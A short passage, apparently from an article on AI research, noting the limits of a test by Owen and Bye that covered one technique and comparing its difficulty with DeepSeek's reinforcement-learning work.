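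The test covered only one technique, and Owen and Bye expect the results to improve quickly. The test was also harder than the task DeepSeek faced, because DeepSeek had experienced researchers, a suitable base model and a formula it had already published, and it knew from OpenAI that large-scale reinforcement learning worked.
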